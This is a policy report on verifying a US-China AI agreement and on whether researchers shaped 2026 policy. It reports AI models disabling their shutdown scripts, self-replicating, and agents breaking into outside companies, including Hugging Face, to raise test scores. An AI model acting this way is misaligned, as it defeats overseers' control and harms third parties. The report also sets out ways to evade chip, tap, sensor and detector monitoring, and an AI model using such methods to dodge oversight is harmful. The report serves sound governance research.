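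Large data centres are hard to hide. By September 2026, the public tracker in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Satellite images can also provide a check on companies' claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that activity at sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates did not match the companies' announcements.

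A full count of chips is much harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If Beijing declared a total, Washington could not tell from sales records whether the total was wrong by several hundred thousand chips. Chinese officials may know where the smuggled chips are and could choose to declare them, but an inspector would want to check whether they had.

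Even a complete count would show only the maximum number of operations the chips could perform in a month, not what they were doing. Compute thresholds rely on that maximum. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors can ignore smaller amounts and check how larger ones are used.

### Six layers of verification

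Baker and colleagues reduce the problem to four claims that a state would have to prove:

- it reports its large uses of compute accurately
- the uses it reports obey the rules
- its known data centres do nothing else on a large scale
- it has no large hidden clusters of chips

A side that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

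| Layer | What it observes | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records, made by the chip, of what it ran | Break the chip's security or build in a back door |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Encrypt the traffic or use links the taps miss |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw and similar signals | Forge the declared work or stay within the margin of error |
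| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Use a small, loyal and closely watched team |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Pick people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked files | Counterintelligence |

Security features built into the chips would reveal the most about how they are used, because each chip would record its own work, but these features are also the hardest to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Under a US-China agreement, each side would rely partly on chips the other had designed. Most hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

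Taps and sensors avoid some of this because inspectors can attach them to existing chips. In the sensor method, inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared training on chips they trust and check whether the results match. They then calculate how much computing all the declared work required and compare that with the amount the power readings imply. If the chips used much more power than the declared work can explain, they were probably also doing undeclared work. However, a modest violation could fall within the measurement error, and a precise check might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

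The other three layers depend on large groups being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could leak information.

Evading one layer of verification often exposes a state to another. A data centre under the sea would be hidden from satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their staff might talk. Secretly altering a chip's design would normally involve many people at the manufacturer, who might also talk.

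How much protection this gives depends on whether the layers fail independently. In Gan's model of a pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time was enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Three independent layers with a 20% chance each would give a combined chance of 49%. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all depend on somebody talking or leaving a trace. A state that can keep thirty people loyal might defeat all three at once, leaving the combined chance little better than 20%. Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems too generous for these three, at least in a country with a powerful security service.

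These are also the only layers that could be used soon. Baker and colleagues think these layers could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until there has been substantial research and construction.

### Trading access for technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organises the subject by what negotiators might want to verify, which makes questions of timing easier to answer. Its main point is that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

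To find out where the chips are, inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, servers in known places could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because another device could then answer in its place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such checks first to enforce American export controls. This would test them before a wider agreement depended on them.

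A second goal is to show that a known data centre is not taking part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the far larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to visit the site but would not have to see any code.

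Governments might also want proof that a safety test was genuine. The developer would have to show that the model it submitted was the one it uses. Even then, inspectors might learn little, because the tests are still poor at measuring many important properties.

Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure processor, fitted beside each AI chip to check its work, could be ready in under two years. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research. They still believe many agreements could be verified at short notice, provided governments let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues put more weight on protecting secrets, so they are more cautious about what could start now. The two teams drew on each other's work, so their broad agreement should not count as two separate findings.

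### A treaty to stop and a plan to slow down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is deliberately low. People could keep using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

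The coalition would need to locate nearly all AI chips, using supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring and inspections. It would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those sites. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or weaken verification. This research ban is the hardest part to check, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large cluster. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

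The six layers do not fully solve the problem of checking compliance with the low thresholds. Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times MIRI's upper limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors or personnel-based methods would be reliable for much smaller activities. Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that the political will is missing and that better ways of developing AI could undermine the draft.

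Plan A would slow AI down instead of stopping it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries first declare their chips and halt all new training, while inspectors check that data centres are only running existing models. Training later resumes in audited clusters, which Alexander calls "whitesites", under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. Around 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, further gains pause almost completely, as *Plan A by AI 2040* explains, and in the scenario this pause lasts until 2040.

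Each stage needs a different check. During the first halt, inspectors only have to tell training from ordinary use. Once training resumes, they have to tell permitted research from forbidden research, which may take an expert. Plan A calls for publishing what happens in research clusters as it happens. Rival companies reading the logs would be harder to fool than visiting auditors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that monthly auditors would leave a developer unchecked between visits and might not recognise dangerous work labelled as safety research.

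Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of useful compute sits in large data centres. Alexander reports that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and concludes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least that share of China's. But a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's own study of covert programmes, which estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the whole world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the total would be 14% of its own, which an American president would find harder to accept than the 1.5% Alexander's figure implies.

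In the project's scenario, China hides such a cluster beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander says the team expects China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish by 2040. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should be more frightened of having no deal, because the open projects, with far more chips, could then get there in months. This is a good argument for preferring the deal to a race, but it does not show that the deal would last, since each government would still fear the other's hidden cluster and might break the agreement first.

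Plan A also lets both countries keep building data centres, so there would be more and more compute to misuse if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson, a critic cited in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls this extra compute "dry tinder". The project's answer is to give each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres, either by withholding a code that the chips need or by seizing buildings in a third country. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that restricting the supply of chips instead would be easier to enforce.

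### How long a hidden cluster would need

A secret cluster needs T = C/(N × s × u) seconds to cross a compute threshold, where C is the threshold in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and utilisation is 40%.

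A cluster of 1,000 chips then performs 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 operations per second. It reaches 10^24 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |

This explains MIRI's limit of 16 chips. A cluster of that size could pass the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need five years to pass the upper one. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would pass the upper threshold in about a month, so inspectors would have only that long to find it. Chips can run several times faster with less precise arithmetic, which would shorten every time in the table.

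A state could also spread its chips across many sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would hold 1,008 chips without any site exceeding the limit. Slow links between sites would make the chips less efficient, but even if utilisation fell from 40% to 10%, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 115 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres.

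Better algorithms cause a different difficulty because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, and Scher and colleagues say this happens rapidly. If, for illustration, that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP run with one twenty-seventh of the compute, or 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored chips could do that in 67 days instead of five years. After a little over four years, the requirement would drop below 10^22 FLOP, and the run would no longer need anyone's approval.

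Negotiators could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve, and MIRI's draft allows for that. But each reduction would bring more small clusters under inspection, until inspectors were visiting universities and ordinary businesses. The other remedy is to slow progress in algorithms. MIRI wants to ban some research for this reason, and Plan A also tries to slow progress, although it publishes research. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences before dangerous capabilities spread.

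### What works in late 2026

In the most encouraging test so far, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detection program learned to recognize permitted activity, such as answering users' questions or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. It was given no examples of training. When Kimpson hid bursts of training among permitted activity, the program caught all 188, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

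Two other teams that Kimpson describes taught their programs with examples of training, and the programs classified 97% and 98% of cases correctly. Some disguises worked much better against these programs. One cut detection to 43%, and another cut it to between 48% and 88% until the researchers added a second test. Kimpson's approach has the advantage of not requiring inspectors to foresee each trick.

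The program's weak point is the initial recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the suspect's own chips. If the operator slipped a minute and a half of training into about 28 minutes of the recording used to set the alarm level, the program missed every instance of one kind of hidden training. It gave no sign of the fault and still passed when Kimpson checked it with undisguised training. Kimpson also used a model far smaller than a frontier system and did not test whether an operator could beat the detector by adjusting the disguise. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

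*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two larger trials that are under way. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with rerunning declared work on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Britain's AI Security Institute has also run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips to test a model without exposing it.

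Other parts have not been built yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic for a device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides could check it later. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design or build the tamper-proof server enclosure, the small cluster that two rivals can both secure, and the tap that monitors all traffic between chips. Alexander estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

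Whether that is realistic may depend on money. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Kokotajlo's team thinks the first verification equipment for Plan A would cost several billion dollars. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A joint trial in one data centre in each country would be a modest start and, unlike laboratory work, would test whether officials will let a rival's inspectors in.

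### What inspection would give away

Both sides have good reasons to refuse inspections. An inspector who can see enough to confirm what a data centre is doing may also see enough to copy the work. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar trade-off for weapons. The most valuable secrets are a model's trained parameters, its algorithms and its data. A list of data centres is less sensitive, although it could serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

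One technical approach is confidential computing, in which a chip runs an approved test on encrypted material and releases only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of it. Its security remains unproven against a hostile state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own confidential computing technology and that of its competitor AMD.

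Another reply is to divide control of a small testing cluster. The inspecting country supplies and guards the chips, so it knows the test isn't rigged. The country under inspection controls the room around them and everything that leaves it, including people and radio signals. If only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, a spy learns very little. But an inspector who gets a "fail" will want to know why, and each answer reveals more. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system could ask the follow-up questions and then have its memory erased. Nobody has shown that an AI auditor would be reliable enough, and both governments would have to trust it.

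Each country might fear that the sensors and taps contain hidden transmitters. The proposed safeguards are simple public designs, no internet connection, and the right to take apart a random sample. These precautions are familiar from nuclear inspections, but each country would have to apply them to thousands or millions of devices. A sensor that measures only electric current reveals much less than a tap that copies data, so it would help if Kimpson's results held up on larger systems.

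Plan A deals with secrecy mostly by having developers publish their research, which leaves an inspector less to steal, though the project would keep the models' parameters private. The companies would lose much of their advantage, and a hidden cluster could use the published methods too. The codes that would let each country switch off the other's chips are even harder to accept, since a rival could use them in a dispute over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but a military planner would still rely on machines that an enemy had some power to stop.

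The one substantive limit that Trump and Xi have agreed on, that a human must take part in military decisions, would be especially hard to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many agreements on AI but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An inspector might have to examine a drone's software or watch a command post at work, and neither army is likely to allow that. Counting chips in data centres would not show whether a human took part.

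## Whether researchers and advocates have changed anything

Inspectors can enter a data centre only after both governments agree, and researchers and advocates outside government have spent years trying to bring such agreements closer. Their work counts as influence only if someone can trace an idea, a person or a text into a decision that would otherwise have gone differently.

The first half of the test is much easier to pass. If a Chinese committee repeats the findings of an American experiment, anyone can compare the two texts. Outsiders can only guess whether the committee would have written much the same thing without the experiment, and its own members might not know. Dates mainly help rule out claims, since a petition can't have caused talks that the governments announced two months before it.

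### Meetings and texts that reached China

Concordia AI counts about a dozen unofficial dialogues on AI between Chinese and Western experts. One of the oldest, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, has met twelve times since October 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Yaqi Li, who wrote the essay and has worked at Fudan University, points out that the meetings continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Their main product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. Li thinks it is more precise than anything the US government has produced, but adds that there is no mechanism for incorporating its definitions into American standards.

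The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American group, has convened five since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Li says the dialogues get their authority from their participants, who also advise their governments. Those participants have access, but nobody has published what they told their governments or what happened next, whereas Hecker could say which evidence changed his Chinese colleagues' minds about nuclear terrorism.

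The idea of red lines did spread among Chinese researchers. In December 2024 a team at Fudan reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves without human help, one of them in nine trials out of ten, and said that AI had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks that set its own red lines. Chinese scientists had clearly begun studying a type of risk that Western researchers were already testing for. Publications may have influenced them more than the meetings did, because the Fudan team compared its results with self-replication tests that OpenAI and Google had reported publicly.

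Contact with Fudan University continued in March 2026, when researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars there to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI. A centre at Fudan later analysed Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause, including the strict limits Anthropic had attached to it. Scholars in Shanghai evidently read such proposals closely, but this does not mean that they recommend them to Beijing.

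Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio leads it. Two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were among the senior advisers to its first full edition. Yao has the attention of China's top leadership, since Xi wrote to him personally in 2024, but that letter was about training scientists. It is hard to find a Chinese decision that officials have credited to the report.

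Chinese institutions have also borrowed from Western approaches to AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association was formed after Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, and it gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments that leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set that December. Anthropic says that few Chinese developers publish safety evaluations. If that is right, companies seem to have found it easier to sign commitments than to act on them.

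The clearest trace of Western work in an official Chinese text is in TC260's framework of September 2026. Its warning about models that disable their own shutdown scripts closely matches an experiment that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. TC260 also warned about models that break out of a test and into outside systems to raise their scores. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI had disclosed such a case on 21 July. Its agents had broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test.

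TC260 attributed its examples to industry reports, so the match is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The match is weaker evidence that the outcome would have been different without the research, because the committee had already adopted the principle of preventing loss of control a year earlier and its framework is not binding.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Advocates' influence is easier to trace in Washington because they work in public there. On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems designing their own successors. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,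 thought this was why so many people could sign, while Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was still too soft for a technology that might destroy civilisation.

More than 1,300 people eventually signed. On the first evening, the list included 546 people from Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, but only 3.3% of OpenAI's staff and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included prominent figures such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

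OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, which was partly their own idea. Anthropic had called in June for a way to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the petition's language and had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. The petition is therefore poor evidence that employees forced their employers to change course. It suggests instead that the two rivals had come to share a worry, and that each wanted the government to solve a problem it said it could not solve alone.

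The petition cannot have caused most of what the American government did about frontier AI that summer. Beijing had confirmed the dialogue on AI in May (South China Morning Post, 2026). News that the talks would take place in September came out a week before the petition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Before the petition, the administration had also suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. It has not publicly started the international effort that the signatories requested.

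What did spread was the vocabulary. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the leading laboratories to agree among themselves on a way to "pace the frontier", in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The Center for American Progress used the same phrase in the title of its advice for the US-China talks. Then on 12 September came an essay by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps:

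1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic's example appears to have influenced OpenAI, though the essay may only have sped up a decision that was already close. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

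If researchers and advocates influenced Trump himself, the most likely example is the White House accord of 29 September. Two weeks after calling the fears about AI "a hoax", he put his name to outside checks on frontier models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that the accord advocated steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies agreed to an external "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an annual visit from a firm the company picked. The accord also has the companies meet regularly to set standards, which is a mild version of Amodei's second step, but it contains nothing about limiting the rate of progress. Treasury officials could have arrived at this structure without reading Amodei, because banks manage risk with much the same layers of control. The dates support, at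 most, the claim that a public campaign by the companies made it easier to get a document they were willing to sign.

### Five proposals and the September agreement

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published its advice at most about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. It listed five results the two governments should aim for, so readers can compare them with what the governments announced.

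| Proposal | Result in September |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, as a channel for AI incidents |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None announced |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November |
| A declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None announced |
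| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and pacing | Separate accounts, neither of which mentioned pacing |

The United States and China adopted one proposal and part of another. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House's wording covers incidents and an exchange of views but doesn't commit either side to discuss speed. Trump was blunter about the other items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," because he said the United States was at least a year ahead.

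The Center for American Progress can't take much credit for the red phone. R Street, which wanted to avoid binding limits, had recommended a hotline in May. Since two groups with such different views both recommended one, officials had probably already thought of it. Bessent also had his own reason for proposing that the countries notify each other of incidents. He wanted to move "from a situation of opacity to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to a Reuters story that appears in *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială* (Ion, 2026).

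For the second proposal, the Center for American Progress took the phrase "genuine security threat" from the Chinese social media post that set out Beijing's conditions in August. On this point, an American advocacy group was bringing a Chinese idea to Washington. Debates about how to influence Beijing tend to overlook influence in this direction.

### The sceptics' case

A Chinese professor gives up very little by signing a statement. International meetings bring contacts and prestige, and someone who wants Western co-authors may discuss human extinction out of courtesy to the hosts. The hosts mostly invite people who already share their concerns. Li describes a similar separation in Washington, where private foundations pay for the safety dialogues while a different group of think tanks, with closer ties to the defence sector, briefs Congress. The dialogues may therefore consist of outsiders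 from one country persuading outsiders from the other. Fudan University points out that when official talks resumed, trade negotiators ran them, not the scientists who had spent years getting to know each other.

The Trump administration openly opposed a slowdown. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before Amodei's essay. Trump responded to the essay by saying that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told companies that were frightened of their own models to stop building them. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*, he said they should "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission or a suspension of competition law to stop. The companies find this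 argument awkward to answer because any one of them could indeed stop. They reply that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

Chinese officials objected to the Americans' framing without taking a position on a pause, but the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage that Alberto quotes. Trump had posted that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Some people in each capital therefore saw a call for restraint as a trick that would benefit the other country. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the American offer of talks and attributed it to fear that Beijing was gaining the advantage.

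Incidents seem to have influenced the American government more than arguments did. Mythos came before the May summit, and the July break-ins came before Bessent's proposal for an incident channel. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to AI systems that get out of control, but also promised to do nothing that might stifle progress, according to ifeng's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). He was preparing for the kind of event advocates had warned about, though he had rejected their remedy.

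Much of this is right, but an incident doesn't determine how a government responds to it. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that crises open brief opportunities for policy, and that officials then tend to reach for solutions specialists have already worked out. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner argued in April 2025 for a limited AI deal with China, when few people expected one from Trump. They pointed to Cold War nuclear hotlines and argued that his preference for deals based on interests rather than shared values might make agreement easier. Later events have supported that argument, but an official could think of copying the hotlines without help from a think tank.

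Researchers also shaped how the July incident was understood. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. Amodei relied on these findings when he argued that the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" and that more capable ones could do catastrophic damage. Without an outside investigation, the break-in might have been seen as an ordinary security failure. This influence is modest, but it does not depend on sympathy from people in power.

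### How companies use the race with China

AI companies have far more money and access than any other advocates, and they have often used China as a reason to avoid regulation, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors argued in April 2026. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws and to preserve their right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had data that American ones lacked. That May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model, although in 2023 he had urged the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful ones.

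The argument was still in use the week the petition appeared. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft had organised a letter four days earlier against limits on open-weight models, called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and 235 companies signed it. OpenAI later signed that letter as well as endorsing the petition. A company can consistently support both, but pacing becomes harder if its rivals can publish models nearly as capable as the best ones.

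Anthropic uses the same rivalry to argue for more regulation. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, calls for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and government power to block dangerous ones. It also calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. His September essay proposing pacing repeats his support for chip controls. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

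The New Indian Express contrasts this with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader would like to pause, but the follower would use the pause to catch up. Making the follower more afraid of a catastrophe ends that situation in the model, but cutting off its chips does not. If the model is right, Amodei gave the least space to the measure that mattered most, which was raising Beijing's fear of a catastrophe. He could answer that Beijing's fears are slow and hard to change, whereas Washington can restrict chips right away.

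Commercial motives also make the companies less persuasive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its speed, because Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks accuses METR of being too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it helps explain why the industry's change of mind had so little effect on the president. When the companies asked for a slowdown in September, Trump answered that the country had to beat China, an argument many of them had spent years making.

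### What Britain and the European Union can do

Other governments can bring the United States and China together, though they can't make either agree to anything. Britain invited China to Bletchley in 2023 over the objections of some British politicians. It could have left China out, as the United States did a year later at its own meeting of safety institutes. Singapore has since played a similar part, and 88 people from 11 countries put their names to its statement of research priorities.

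Britain's other contribution is the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 to test frontier models. In September 2025 Anthropic said that testing by the institute and its American counterpart had exposed a flaw serious enough that it restructured part of its safeguards. This is about as clear a case of influence as this field offers, because the company itself described what it changed and why. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so Chinese laboratories can use it without permission. But the institute has access to American models before release only because the companies allow it. It can test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but only after they are published.

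The European Union can regulate both countries' companies because its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer has to assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025 and Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

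In principle, then, Brussels could ask DeepSeek and OpenAI for the same safety documents, which neither Washington nor Beijing could easily ask of the other's companies. But the rules have some large gaps. Training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the computation needed to reach the threshold. A Chinese company might also prefer to leave Europe, and Europeans could still download its open models from elsewhere. The rules are weakest for systems that a developer never sells. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that the company said it never meant to release, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act.

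### Which methods need Beijing's consent

Most methods that have had a traceable effect work without China's agreement. Advocates planning their next year should give a good deal of weight to whether a method needs that agreement.

| Method | Needs Beijing's consent? | Clearest trace so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | No | Chinese tests for self-replication |
| Disclosing incidents | No | Warnings in TC260's 2026 framework |
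| Building verification tools | Only to use them in China | Small trials in the West |
| Lobbying at home | No | American state laws |
| Unofficial dialogues | Yes | A shared glossary and agreed red lines |

Publishing safety research is the simplest approach. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might gain even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide. Some of this research could also be misused, so the argument is stronger for publishing ways to control a model than for publishing everything learned while testing it.

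Amodei describes another way for good practice to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them. This seems plausible in San Francisco, but it probably has little effect in Hangzhou, because few engineers are choosing between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between the United States and China, good practice has to spread mostly through published work, rather than through gossip and recruitment as it does within California.

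Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the United States could influence China a great deal by being honest about what it sees its own AI systems do, including accidents, and how it responds. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and letting the Chinese side ask questions. A company's embarrassing admission is easier to believe than a warning because the company gains little by inventing the admission. TC260 appears to have picked up the incident in about two months, and that speed supports Toner's view.

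But it matters what a company discloses. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, some Chinese officials saw an American weapon. The Hugging Face disclosure was about agents that their own developer had failed to contain, which is much harder to read as a threat from Washington. Beijing can also use such candour in its arguments. The August post that set out Beijing's conditions included the question of why the United States should propose rules for China before investigating its own companies.

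Verification tools are useful to China only if it accepts them, but engineers can build them and test them by attacking them now, and having them ready would shorten any later negotiation. Brundage and Werner suggest a related project that the US could start without an agreement, in which the government would pay to repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. The repairs would make Chinese companies safer too, and they would show some US restraint that Beijing could check by reading the code.

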